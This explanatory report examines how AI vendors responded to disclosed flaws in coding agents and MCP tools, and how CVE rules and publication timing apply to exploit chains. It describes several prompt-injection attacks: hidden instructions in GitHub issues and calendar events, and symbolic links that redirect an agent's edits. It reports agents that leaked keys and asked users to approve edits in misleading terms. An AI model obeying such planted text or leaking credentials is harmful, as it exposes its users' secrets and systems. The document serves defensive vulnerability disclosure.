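Guan's first report to Anthropic showed only that the agent would run harmless commands. When Anthropic asked for a more serious demonstration, he got the agent to reveal an Anthropic key and a GitHub token. In November Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the severity score to 9.4 out of 10. It also told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." The payment is hard to reconcile with a critical score, unless Anthropic thought the tool was never meant to withstand such attacks. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used, but he says another command would achieve the same result.

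Google's agent posted its own key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and credited five researchers. Guan quotes no objection from the company.

Copilot was a harder target. GitHub had added three protections against credential theft, and the attack couldn't start until a user assigned the issue to the agent. But the user couldn't see the hidden instructions. GitHub first closed the report as "Informative," a label for reports that a vendor doesn't plan to act on, saying that it already knew about the problem and couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's own code that GitHub had tried to keep these credentials away from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

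All three companies had paid bug bounties for the attack, but none had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory when Guan's post came out. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (The Register) that none of them answered her questions.

### "It works as designed"

Some useful features are inherently dangerous, such as a tool's ability to run commands. A vendor that treated every such feature as a flaw would have to remove most of what it sells. Anthropic gave this kind of answer in the STDIO dispute, and so did three vendors to the AI security company Mindgard.

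Coding agents usually ask once whether the user trusts a project folder. They then load settings from it, some of which can start programs. In February 2026 Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents also load later changes to those settings without asking again. An attacker who hacked one colleague's account could therefore change a file and have a program start on everyone else's computer. All three companies closed the reports, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Anthropic argued that trusting a folder includes trusting what people add to it later, and that developers should review the changes. OpenAI also worried that users who saw too many prompts would stop reading them.

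The vendors have a point, because someone who can change a trusted project can often hide harmful code in its tests too. But Mindgard argues convincingly that users would rarely see a new prompt, because these settings rarely change. Visual Studio Code already prompts users again when an MCP server's configuration changes, and Cursor took 13 days to fix a very similar flaw, which received a CVE ID.

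A refusal can fairly be judged by whether the vendor tells users what the design allows at the moment they have to rely on it. According to Mindgard, the trust dialogs don't mention future changes, so this refusal fails that test. Anthropic did better with its security reviewer after Guan's report. Its documentation now warns that the tool isn't hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. The warning is honest, but projects presumably want a security reviewer most for code from people they don't know.

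If a vendor won't change the design, the finder can ask it to document the behaviour. A vendor that considers the behaviour intended has little reason to keep it secret. The finder can also, as Mindgard did, point to competitors that have changed the same behaviour.

### "The user approved it"

An agent that asks for permission has to be able to act on the answer. If vendors were responsible for every bad decision their users made, they would have to block many actions that users want. The user's approval is therefore a reasonable defence for a vendor, but only if the user knew what they were approving.

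In July 2026 the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which covers an attack on six AI coding assistants. The attacker prepares a project in which one file is a symbolic link, a pointer to a file elsewhere on the computer. When the agent edits what looks like a project file, it changes the other file instead, which can give the attacker control of the machine.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but gave no further updates. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the folder and had then approved the edit.

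But Claude Code had already identified the file in its written reasoning as a link to something more sensitive, and it asked the user only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Wiz seems right to argue, as VentureBeat did about STDIO, that consent requires accurate information. A defence based on consent wouldn't work for Windsurf or Amazon's assistant, which both changed the file before asking.

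Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. That would make its refusal much easier to defend. However, Wiz's table of results lists a later version, 2.1.42, without explaining the difference, so the warning may not have covered this attack. If Anthropic had already fixed the problem, it could have said so in February instead of citing its threat model.

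Vendors can also blame the user's settings, which is their best argument against part of Comment and Control. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, so some projects would be exposed only if they had chosen a riskier setup. Guan acknowledges this in his post.

Repeating an attack with default settings can show whether a user's configuration was at fault. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested each vendor's agent on the vendor's own repository with its default configuration. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors then couldn't blame a user's mistake. A finder who doesn't have permission to test a vendor's repository can copy the recommended setup into their own. Screenshots of every prompt are also worth sending because they show what the user could have known.

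### "It is outside our threat model"

A threat model sets out which attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Vendors have to exclude some attacks, because no ordinary application can protect a computer from someone who already controls it. But a vendor that excludes an attack leaves it for someone else to stop, and it isn't always clear who could.

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They run without a sandbox and have the same access to the computer as the user. In February 2026 the security company LayerX put instructions for downloading and running some code in a Google Calendar event, then told Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it." Claude passed the instructions to another extension, Desktop Commander, which can run programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to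 Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and counts 50 affected extensions.

LayerX says Anthropic decided not to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model," along with an explanation that the MCP integration was designed for local development. CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't dispute the facts.

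LayerX overstates its case by calling the attack "zero-click," since the user has to type a request and must already have installed both extensions. It also says no confirmation prompt appeared, but Claude Desktop normally asks before each tool call, and LayerX doesn't explain which settings it used. If its researchers had turned the prompts off, Anthropic would have a stronger argument.

It's hard to name anyone besides Anthropic who could break this chain. A calendar has to accept events containing all sorts of text, Desktop Commander exists to run programs, and neither developer can see what the other's product is doing. Anthropic's Claude Desktop connects the two, and Anthropic runs the marketplace that makes both easy to install. The user could remove one of the extensions, but would first have to realise that a calendar and a command tool are dangerous together. Anthropic's refusal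 is therefore harder to justify here than in the STDIO dispute, where the developers of the affected products could add the missing checks themselves.

When a vendor says another company is responsible, the finder can ask which company should stop the attack and what it should change. If the vendor can answer, its refusal may be sound, and the finder knows whom to contact next. If that company sends the finder back to the first vendor, it's worth asking both for permission to share their replies.

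The vendors that replied to Wiz, LayerX and Mindgard put more responsibility on users than on other vendors, so asking a vendor to warn its users may be the only step a researcher can still take privately.

A vendor's refusal may not be permanent. In the forum thread *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*, a commenter says he found a symbolic-link flaw in Claude Code in August 2025, but Anthropic's policy excluded such flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) shows that a flaw of this type received a CVE ID the following April. The commenter's account is unconfirmed, but it would make sense to keep a rejected report and resubmit it if the vendor's policy changes.

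### "We already know" or "we can't reproduce it"

Vendors are often right when they say that a flaw is already known or that they can't reproduce it. Several people may report the same flaw, and an agent may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. GitHub gave Guan both answers about the same report, which is odd because a company that knows about a problem should normally be able to reproduce it. GitHub may have known about the general weakness but failed to repeat his particular attack.

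A vendor that already knew about a reported flaw should be able to give dates. On 3 April 2026, Guan reported a way around the sandbox that limits which websites Claude Code can contact, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said it had published the fix in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March. Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version, but anyone can check a public code change, so Anthropic's refusal to treat the report as new looks sound. That does not settle whether Anthropic should have warned its users.

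A finder who hears that a flaw is known can ask when the vendor learned of it, when it expects to have a fix and what it has told users. If the vendor can't reproduce the attack, the finder can send whatever details the first report left out. Guan's second message to GitHub is a good model. He showed that GitHub's own engineers had tried to prevent the unexpected result, which made it harder for GitHub to dismiss it as a known limitation.

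### "We no longer maintain it"

No company can maintain every product forever, and it's better to retire one openly than to leave users expecting fixes. A vendor's reply that a product is retired is strongest if the vendor retired it before the report arrived and told its users. That reply was weaker for Anthropic's Slack server, which Anthropic archived only after Rehberger's report.

The finder can ask for something easier than a fix, such as a notice on the download page that names the flaw and suggests a replacement. The vendor can usually add one without changing the code. If it refuses, the finder can only turn to the owners of other links in the exploit chain or to anyone who maintains a copy of the software.

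### Paying or fixing without telling users

A vendor can have good reasons to fix a flaw quietly. An announcement tells attackers where to look, and people who use an online service or update automatically may not need to do anything. GitHub also had no complete fix to announce, because it was still looking for ways to restrict what Copilot could reach.

But many developers don't update automatically. They pin the tools in their automated jobs to one version until they decide to change it, often so that a faulty or malicious update can't get in unnoticed. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, they "may never know they are vulnerable." Security scanners are little help, because they generally find old versions by comparing them with published advisories.

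Updating doesn't undo a theft either, because a copied key keeps working until its owner replaces it. Lyons notes that an attacker could change the title back to something harmless and delete the agent's comment, so the owner might see nothing wrong. An advisory could tell people to check their logs and replace their keys. Without one, a project could install the fix on time and still leave an attacker with access.

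An earlier Claude Code flaw shows how quiet fixes can fail careful users. The strictest network setting, which should have blocked all connections, allowed all of them, and the people who chose it had good reason to think they were safe. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. The CVE ID was for a software library inside Claude Code, and Guan says that users of Claude Code itself got no warning.

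A quiet fix does little harm if the vendor can update everyone and is confident that nothing leaked. If some users must upgrade, change a setting or replace a key, the vendor should tell them. After Wiz's report, for example, Amazon's fix reached most users automatically, and the company published a bulletin for those whose networks blocked the update.

It makes sense for the finder to ask for an advisory before the fix ships, while the vendor still wants the finder's cooperation. The request should cover the affected versions and what users need to check. If the vendor refuses, the finder can publish those details, but should first check whether accepting a bounty restricts what they can publish.

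### Related flaws in August 2026

Meged presented his attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Like Guan, he had stolen secrets from agents that run on GitHub Actions. He tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, but not Copilot. He found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Witts reports that the vendors had fixed all the flaws by the time of the talk. For example, OpenAI separated two jobs that had shared a workspace, and Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust.

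This time Anthropic and Google also told their users. Google published an advisory, *Gemini CLI* (2026), on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. It lists the fixed versions, tells people who have pinned an old one to upgrade, and asks them to review their automated jobs. It also warns that the fix may stop some existing jobs from working properly. The CVE ID came two months later, on 24 June, when MITRE published its record of CVE-2026-12537, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which gives the flaw a score of 10.

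Anthropic's record had appeared the day before. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) describes CVE-2026-54316, a way to leak data through a website that Claude Code could contact without asking the user. Its severity score is 6.0, and version 2.1.163 fixes it. Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, says users on automatic updates already have the fix and advises others to upgrade. Both records came out about a month before Meged first described his findings publicly. When the records appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

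These records don't fill the gap that Guan complained about. CVE-2026-54316 applies to Claude Code, while his report concerned a separate tool, Claude Code Security Review. CVE-2026-12537 concerns a malicious settings file, not instructions in an issue. Google's advisory comes closer because it also warns about prompt injection in jobs that sort public issues. Users who had pinned an old version of Gemini CLI and followed the advice would have upgraded and checked the kind of job Guan attacked. Anthropic's advisory gave users of its security reviewer no comparable reason to check their jobs.

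### How fair is the criticism of AI vendors?

Lyons accused Anthropic, Google and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, of failing to warn their users about Comment and Control, and the facts largely support her. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation, but users who had installed the tool months earlier had little reason to read it again.

These companies all paid Guan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fixed everything Meged found, so they don't simply disown their flaws. Their responses seem to depend heavily on the type of flaw. Google and Anthropic were more willing to repair a protection that had failed than to add one they had never promised. Google fixed the symbolic-link problem and redesigned Gemini CLI's trust model, but refused Mindgard's request that it ask users again when a trusted folder changes. Anthropic fixed specific failures in Claude Code but rejected reports from Mindgard,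 LayerX and Wiz about what users had agreed to.

The published cases probably make vendors look worse than they are, because a refusal is more newsworthy than a routine fix. Wiz, LayerX and Mindgard also sell security products, so they benefit when people worry about AI agents. But the vendors could answer much of the criticism by publishing their reasons and fix dates. Anthropic gave a convincing explanation of the duplicate report when SecurityWeek asked for one.

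Some finders get no answer they can test. Windsurf took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report. The post *Clinejection* describes a worse case from February 2026, in which an attacker could have used an issue-sorting agent to tamper with releases of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The researcher tried several times to reach Cline's team, without success. Cline fixed the problem only after the post was public.

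## How CVE identifiers are assigned when a chain crosses vendors

A vendor that rejects a report won't normally give the flaw a CVE ID, but the flaw may still get one. Of the three main cases, the GitHub leak has no ID, the Slack leak has one, and the products in OX Security's STDIO research have 12.

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE ID. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, while others are research companies, coordinators or government teams. All CNAs work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. In these rules, "must" means mandatory, "should" means recommended and "may" means optional.

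All three cases became public under version 4.1.0, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The programme can't apply new rules to old IDs, so it would be unfair to judge those decisions by the current text alone. Four of the changes in the revision history matter for exploit chains:

| Subject | Version 4.1.0 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
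| Insecure default settings | Should count as vulnerabilities | Should count if they are surprising or directly exploitable, but a CNA may exclude defaults that are well documented and widely known |
| Vendor agrees that an unpublished flaw exists but won't assign an ID | The requester must open a dispute | Another suitable CNA may assign one without a dispute |
| Vendor takes ID requests only under restrictive terms | No rule | The vendor loses its right to decide first |
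| Attack gets past an imperfect protection | Shouldn't count, unless the product claimed to detect that pattern | Shouldn't count, unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw |

### How many vulnerabilities does a chain contain?

A CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists. The programme's definition covers both a weakness in a product and "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The second part suits agent chains because letting strangers read private files can violate a policy that nobody has written down.

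The CNA then has to decide how many IDs to assign. Two flaws should get different IDs if they are independently fixable (rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11). Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should count as one vulnerability (4.1.10), and a CNA must not give a second ID to a flaw that depends fully on another (4.2.15). The programme's example is a buffer overflow that happens only after an integer overflow. If a CNA can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID (4.2.12).

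These rules can conflict, as they do in the Slack leak. The server's developers could turn off previews without Slack's help, and Slack could change its default without theirs, so there seem to be two independently fixable flaws. But each behaviour is harmless without the other, so changing either one stops the leak. Counting one vulnerability makes more sense, because the programme's memory example works the same way and the rule for doubtful cases also favours one ID.

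A link in a chain needs its own CVE ID only if it would be a flaw without the rest of the chain. For example, an MCP server that returned files the user's token didn't allow would be flawed on its own. A chain with five links therefore won't normally get five IDs.

The link where a model follows planted instructions will rarely qualify for a CVE identifier. Developers train models to resist such instructions, but this training is an imperfect protection, and under rule 4.1.6 bypassing an imperfect protection shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. A finder could object that the training is fundamentally ineffective, but that would be hard to argue for a model that resisted 99.5% of the attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

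A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't refuse an ID just because the product uses AI (rule 4.2.3). The CVE programme's AI Working Group has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get IDs. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which approves the rules, the group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. This suggests that a finder should request an ID for what an agent did with the planted text.

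### Shared code and shared functionality

When many products have the same problem because they share vulnerable code, as with an OpenSSL bug like Heartbleed, a CNA must assign one ID for all of them (4.2.13). If the products don't share the code, or the CNA isn't sure whether they do, each should get its own ID.

Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functionality or specification. The number of IDs depends on whether a secure way to use it exists:

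| Does a secure way exist? | Number of IDs |
|---|---|
| Yes | One for each known vulnerable product |
| No | One in total |
| The CNA isn't sure | One for each known vulnerable product |

The first two are mandatory and the third is a recommendation. A CNA that is unsure should do the opposite here of what it would do under rule 4.2.12, so it has to know which question it is unsure about. It should assign one ID if it is unsure whether two links in a chain are separate flaws, but many if it is unsure whether a protocol has a secure use.

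### Who decides?

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor, gets the first chance to assign an ID. The podcast We Speak CVE presented this right of first refusal as a new concept when version 4.0 of the rules came out in 2024.

An exploit chain can involve several CNAs. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* reports that their scopes increasingly overlap because the programme has recruited nearly 500 CNAs. CNAs that know about the same unpublished flaw should work together on its ID. If they can't agree, the lowest-level organisation that supervises them all decides. This may be a Root, which is responsible for a group of CNAs.

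If a vendor that is a CNA learns of a flaw in a component it uses, and the component's upstream supplier is also a CNA, the vendor must defer to the supplier on assigning a CVE ID (4.2.16.6). This prevents two companies from assigning separate IDs to the same flaw. In a disputed chain, however, the supplier that decides first may consider the behaviour normal. The rule also does not specify whether a service that a customer connects, such as a chat platform, counts as an upstream dependency.

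The process after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. If the flaw is public, the vendor's CNA has 72 hours to respond. If the CNA refuses or doesn't respond, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The replacement is often a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA will take. The process could take six days if the Root learns of the refusal immediately.

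Unpublished flaws have no such timetable. If the vendor agrees that a vulnerability exists but won't assign an ID, a requester that is itself a suitable CNA may assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do it. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether a finder who isn't a CNA can also ask a CNA of last resort.

If the vendor says there is no vulnerability, the requester must use the dispute procedure. The CVE Program (2022) established the first version of that procedure in September 2022. Disputes began with the CNA that owned the scope and then moved up through the Roots, so a finder would often have had to start with the company that had just denied the vulnerability. A second version took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

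A new rule (3.2.4.2) requires CNAs to offer a way to request an ID without accepting terms that would interfere with assigning it or publishing the record. A vendor that took requests only through a bug bounty with strict secrecy terms would lose its right of first refusal, and the finder could go to another CNA. The rule probably doesn't release finders from bounty terms they have already accepted, so it makes sense to request the ID separately before agreeing to any.

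### Does the procedure reward publishing?

If a vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, the finder may get a faster decision by publishing the flaw. Publication starts the 72-hour limits, while the CNA rules give no deadline for a private dispute. This is an inference from the rules. The programme doesn't describe the limits as an incentive, and none of the three cases shows a finder publishing in order to get an ID.

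The difference makes sense because people need a common name for a flaw as soon as they start discussing it in public. But the effect could be stronger for agent chains than for ordinary bugs, since several vendors may each sincerely believe that their own product works correctly, which would give the finder a reason to publish before anyone had agreed to fix anything.

Publishing is still risky because the Root may side with the vendor, and users would then be exposed with no CVE ID assigned. A private dispute can also succeed. CVE Board minutes describe one in which a second CNA acted for a researcher after a vendor's CNA had received the report. The two sides disagreed about whether there was a vulnerability, and the investigators asked for more time. The disputing CNA eventually published a record. A finder without a CNA's support may find the process harder.

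A deadline for private disputes would reduce the incentive to publish. It would have to be longer than 72 hours because a Root might need to reproduce an attack that runs through several products.

### The Slack server: one product with an unsafe default

The Slack leak fits the rules fairly well. Anthropic's server posted messages through a Slack function that developers could use securely by setting two fields to turn previews off, so rule 4.2.14 required the server to have its own ID. VulnCheck assigned one, and its advisory lists "all default deployments" as affected, which also matches the rule on insecure defaults.

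By the same reasoning, every other product that posts a model's links with link previews enabled would get its own CVE ID. PromptArmor's public test identified several candidates, including Cursor's Slackbot.

VulnCheck could perhaps have listed Slack as well, since one record can name several products. The 2025 rules had no exception for well-documented defaults, and Slack's servers fetch links from apps by default. Slack would have a better defence under the 2026 rules, because it documents link previews and now advises developers to turn them off for messages from a language model.

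Rule 4.1.3.6 may discourage a platform from changing its default. If a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that a vulnerability existed. A vendor that wants to avoid a CVE ID could offer the safer setting as an option instead. There is no evidence that Slack reasoned this way, and a desire to avoid breaking harmless apps is a simpler explanation for its choice.

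Anthropic had archived the server and offered no more fixes, so the CVE record should carry the "unsupported-when-assigned" tag, which is mandatory for such products. The copy in GCVE has no tags. Its description calls the server "deprecated," but a program that filters records by tag would miss that.

The version information is worse, because the record marks version "0" as affected and gives every other version the default status "unaffected." VulnCheck presumably meant that all versions were vulnerable, but a scanner that interpreted the data literally would report most users as safe.

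### MCP STDIO: does a secure way to use it exist?

OX Security traces its findings to one root cause in MCP's official SDKs. If the SDK code itself is vulnerable, rule 4.2.13 calls for one ID that all the products share. Anthropic and the maintainers of two related libraries said the code works as intended. A CNA that accepts their view must instead decide whether developers can use STDIO securely.

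Judging by OX Security's advice, the vulnerable products can be fixed without changing the SDK. OX tells developers to block outside input to the STDIO settings, or to let users choose only from trusted commands set in advance. LiteLLM also released a fixed version while the SDK stayed the same. A separate CVE ID for each vulnerable product was therefore the right result.

OX's best counterargument is Flowise, whose developers tried to filter the commands and failed. That shows secure use is difficult, which might leave a CNA unsure whether it is possible. But an unsure CNA should still assign separate IDs, and would assign a single ID only if it firmly concluded that secure use is impossible.

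Rule 4.2.14 determines how many CVE IDs the problem gets, in this case 12, but not who should fix it. An SDK that can be used securely may still be so easy to misuse that its maintainers ought to change it.

OX Security lists LangFlow and Letta as "Unassigned," which is harder to explain because a CNA must assign an ID to each known vulnerable product. Letta has fixed its own website, but OX lists every self-hosted version as affected. Both flaws are public, so the 72-hour procedure is available. Perhaps nobody has completed a request, or a CNA has disagreed with OX.

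In its advice for a 2026 pilot with AI researchers, the CVE Program recommends against assigning an ID if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. That might exclude flaws in a tool meant for one developer's laptop. It would be a poor reason to exclude flaws in LangFlow, since OX found hundreds of exposed installations.

Windsurf was the only coding tool to get a CVE ID from OX's research, because the others require at least one click. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as saying the finding isn't a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or deny the file change. That answer can't apply to a public website where the attacker fills in the settings. The CVE rules have no general exception for approved actions, so a CNA has to judge whether an attacker who gets a user to click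 without understanding what they are approving has violated a security policy.

Another reason some vendors gave OX was that the commands run inside a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Under rule 4.1.2, a vulnerability needs a security impact, such as more access for the attacker. Free computing power could qualify, but the case is weaker if the product's purpose is to run its users' code.

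The rule on deferring to an upstream supplier would also have been awkward to follow because, as Tom's Hardware notes, MCP had only recently moved to the Linux Foundation. A product maker that considered the SDK vulnerable would have had to find out which organisation's CNA, if any, now had the right to decide first.

### The GitHub leak: which product would the record name?

The GitHub leak is the hardest of the three to classify. The server let an agent move between public and private repositories, which many users might find surprising, and surprising defaults should count as vulnerabilities. But it returned only what the user's token allowed. A broad token and "Always Allow" are choices by an authorised user, and under the rules such choices should not count as vulnerabilities if people commonly understand them.

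Claude Desktop is another candidate for a CVE ID, because it used the server's functions and a safer way to use them existed. For example, it could have stopped the agent from moving between repositories in one session. But if lacking that safeguard makes Claude Desktop vulnerable, nearly every MCP client of the time would need an ID for the same reason.

None of this points clearly to one product, but the rules cover uncertainty. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an ID so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue (4.4.3). This rule seems to fit the leak. GitHub's server would have been the most practical product to name, because a change there could have broken the chain and most of the readers who needed a warning used it.

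Herkos links the missing ID to Invariant's description of the leak as an architectural problem. There is no public sign that anyone asked GitHub or a Root for an ID. A request would have put some pressure on them to respond, since the leak was public from the start and the 72-hour limits applied. The rules set no deadline for requests, so someone could still make one, though GitHub could now respond by pointing to its advice on narrow tokens and to lockdown mode.

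For the later flaw in lockdown mode, NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026) lists GitHub as the source. GitHub had promised that the mode would behave in a specific way, and it did not.

### When every product meets its own specification

An exploit chain can satisfy the definition of a vulnerability and still not fit in a CVE record. The definition covers a set of conditions that violates a policy, and those conditions could span several products. But a record must list at least one product as "affected" or "unknown," and it has no field for a combination of products that is unsafe even when each product works correctly.

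A CNA could list every product in the chain and mark the disputed ones "unknown." This would stretch the meaning of that status, which the programme intends mainly for products that nobody has finished investigating. A vendor could also object to appearing in the record. The CNA could then mark the record as disputed and explain why, so users would still have an identifier and both sides of the argument.

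Vendors might accept this more readily if an ID implied less blame. At a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security said that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). On that view, a leak can get an ID before anyone agrees who is at fault. In practice, a record with one company's product in its title appears to blame that company. Supabase found that even an ordinary headline can have this effect.

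If a consensus forms around a problem like this, the programme must consider changing its rules (4.4.4). The forum supported more work on CVE data and processes but reached no clear agreement on larger changes.

### What users lose

Without an ID, a leak has no standard name. Invariant Labs calls the GitHub attack a toxic agent flow, DevClass calls it a prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP, and Herkos files it under "exfil through an approved tool." A security team that searched for one of these phrases could miss the other accounts. Scanners would find nothing, and a company that sets repair deadlines by CVE ID would not set one for the leak.

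Giving related flaws several unconnected IDs causes a different problem, because an administrator can fix one flaw without learning of the others. In the record for Jaaz, one of the products in OX's research, MITRE, which assigned the ID, put "n/a" in the vendor, product and version fields (GCVE, 2026). The description names Jaaz 1.0.30, so a person can identify the software, but a scanner that reads only those fields can't. The record's only link to the related flaws is a reference to OX's advisory. An administrator who fixed Jaaz and never opened that page wouldn't learn that the company's copy of LangFlow had the same weakness.

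Under rule 4.1.14, CNAs should explain how IDs relate to one another when useful, and may do so in a record's description and references. Each STDIO record could have named the common cause and listed the other IDs. The three records for Marzouk's schema chain could also have mentioned one another.

Linking a chain's CVE records takes coordination, because different CNAs often write them and publish them on different days. The first record can't list IDs that don't exist yet, and it shouldn't reveal an unfixed flaw in someone else's product. CNAs can add the links later, since they should update a record when important information changes. The finder may be the only person who knows all the IDs, so once everything is public, they could send each CNA the full list with a sentence about the shared cause.

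The CVE system may eventually include better links between records. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the July forum that CVE data should show exploit paths and the relationships between vulnerabilities. Participants at an October 2025 workshop also discussed a pilot for suppliers to act as authorised data publishers, which can add information to existing records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025). Letting the makers of downstream products add their own status this way would help with an ordinary flaw in a shared library, but it wouldn't have connected the STDIO flaws, because the SDK they share has no CVE record of its own.

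## Setting a publication date and using a coordinator

When one vendor fixes one bug, the finder and the vendor can publish as soon as users have the fix. The vendors in an exploit chain finish their fixes on different days, and some never change anything, so the finder has to work out which of those days should determine the publication date.

### When does a chain close?

Most of the earlier leaks had three stages. The attacker's instructions had to steer the agent, the agent had to open something private, and the data had to get out. An attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. For instance, an agent that can't leak a password through a link preview may still be able to post it publicly.

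The attacker needs every stage of the chain, so blocking any one stage stops the attack. A stage is blocked only when every way of completing it has been fixed. Each stage is therefore blocked on the latest of its fix dates, and the chain stops working on the earliest date that any stage is blocked.

In an invented example, a coding agent can open a private project and can post to both a team chat and a public forum:

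| Stage | Option | Day of the fix | Day the stage closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions steer the agent | Planted text in a public issue | Never | Never |
| The agent opens private data | A token that covers the private project | 90 | 90 |
| The data gets out | A link preview in the team chat | 30 | Never, because the public post still works |
| | A post on the public forum | Never | |

With ∞ for "never," the calculation is:

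Closing day = min(∞, 90, max(30, ∞)) = min(∞, 90, ∞) = 90

If the finder published on day 30, when the chat platform turned off previews, attackers could use the chain for another 60 days. But the finder doesn't have to wait for the model provider, which may never release a fix.

The finder can also use the calculation to decide which vendor to press for a faster fix. If the agent's maker blocked public posts on day 60, the last way out would close that day and the finder could publish a month earlier. The publication date would not change if the chat platform turned off previews on day 10 instead of day 30.

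The dates should be the days when users are protected, which can be much later than when vendors release fixes. FIRST lists several reasons users put off updates, including the time testing takes and the fear that an update will break something. If the day-90 fix is a new version that most users install within a month, day 120 is a better date. A fix that a company makes on its own servers can protect everyone at once.

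A fix also has to close its option completely. According to Guan, the option stayed open after Anthropic blocked a single command in its security reviewer. Training a model to obey planted text less often is worthwhile, but it doesn't give the finder a date when the option closes.

### Weaknesses that outlive the chain

On day 90 the model still follows planted instructions, and the agent can still post in public. Another chain could combine those two weaknesses with a different source of private data, such as a mailbox. Some attackers might only want the agent to post spam under its user's name, which requires no private data. The finder's write-up would explain both remaining weaknesses to anyone who read it.

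According to FIRST, a conference paper in January 2015 described how an attacker could run code through Apache Commons Collections, a Java library, in certain circumstances. In November, a blog post published exploits for several products using the paper's method. Nobody had directly warned the library's developers or the makers of those products.

A single vendor's fix can reveal part of a chain too. If the chat platform announces on day 30 that it has stopped AI agents from leaking data through previews, attackers have 60 days to look for another way to get data out. The finder can ask the platform to describe the change only as a new default for previews. An open-source project can't hide a fix as easily because anyone can read the changed code, so the finder may have to ask the maintainers to hold back the change until the agreed date.

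### Choosing how to publish

| Option | In the invented example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One date for everyone | The finder and all the vendors publish on day 90 | Any of them could leak the details early |
| Staged publication | The chat platform announces its change on day 30, and the finder publishes the whole chain on day 90 | The first announcement may give the rest away |
| Early notice without details | The finder names the product to update on day 85 and explains the chain on day 90 | The notice may be enough of a hint |
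| Publication after a refusal | The finder publishes although a vendor won't make a change | Some users may have no fix |

Publishing on a single date makes it easy for the vendors' advisories to refer to one another and gives users the full account at once. It works best when all the vendors can be ready at about the same time. Staged publication suits a chain whose vendors will be ready at very different times, provided that each can describe its own change without revealing how the flaws combine. It also lets users who have to change a setting do so weeks before the full account appears.

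In FIRST's use case 3, early notice, the finder or a vendor discloses the affected product, the worst possible impact and where advisories will appear, but not the type of flaw or the code changes. On 28 April 2016 the OpenSSL team gave five days' notice that a release on 3 May would fix several serious flaws. Oracle also gives five days' notice of its quarterly security updates. FIRST says this approach is common when many vendors are affected and secrecy is hard to keep.

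Advance notice may work less well for agent chains. OpenSSL has a large codebase, so attackers who read its notice still had a lot of code to search. A notice that named an AI agent and a chat platform and warned of data theft would give an experienced attacker most of the information they needed. The finder could reduce the risk by naming only the product that users have to update.

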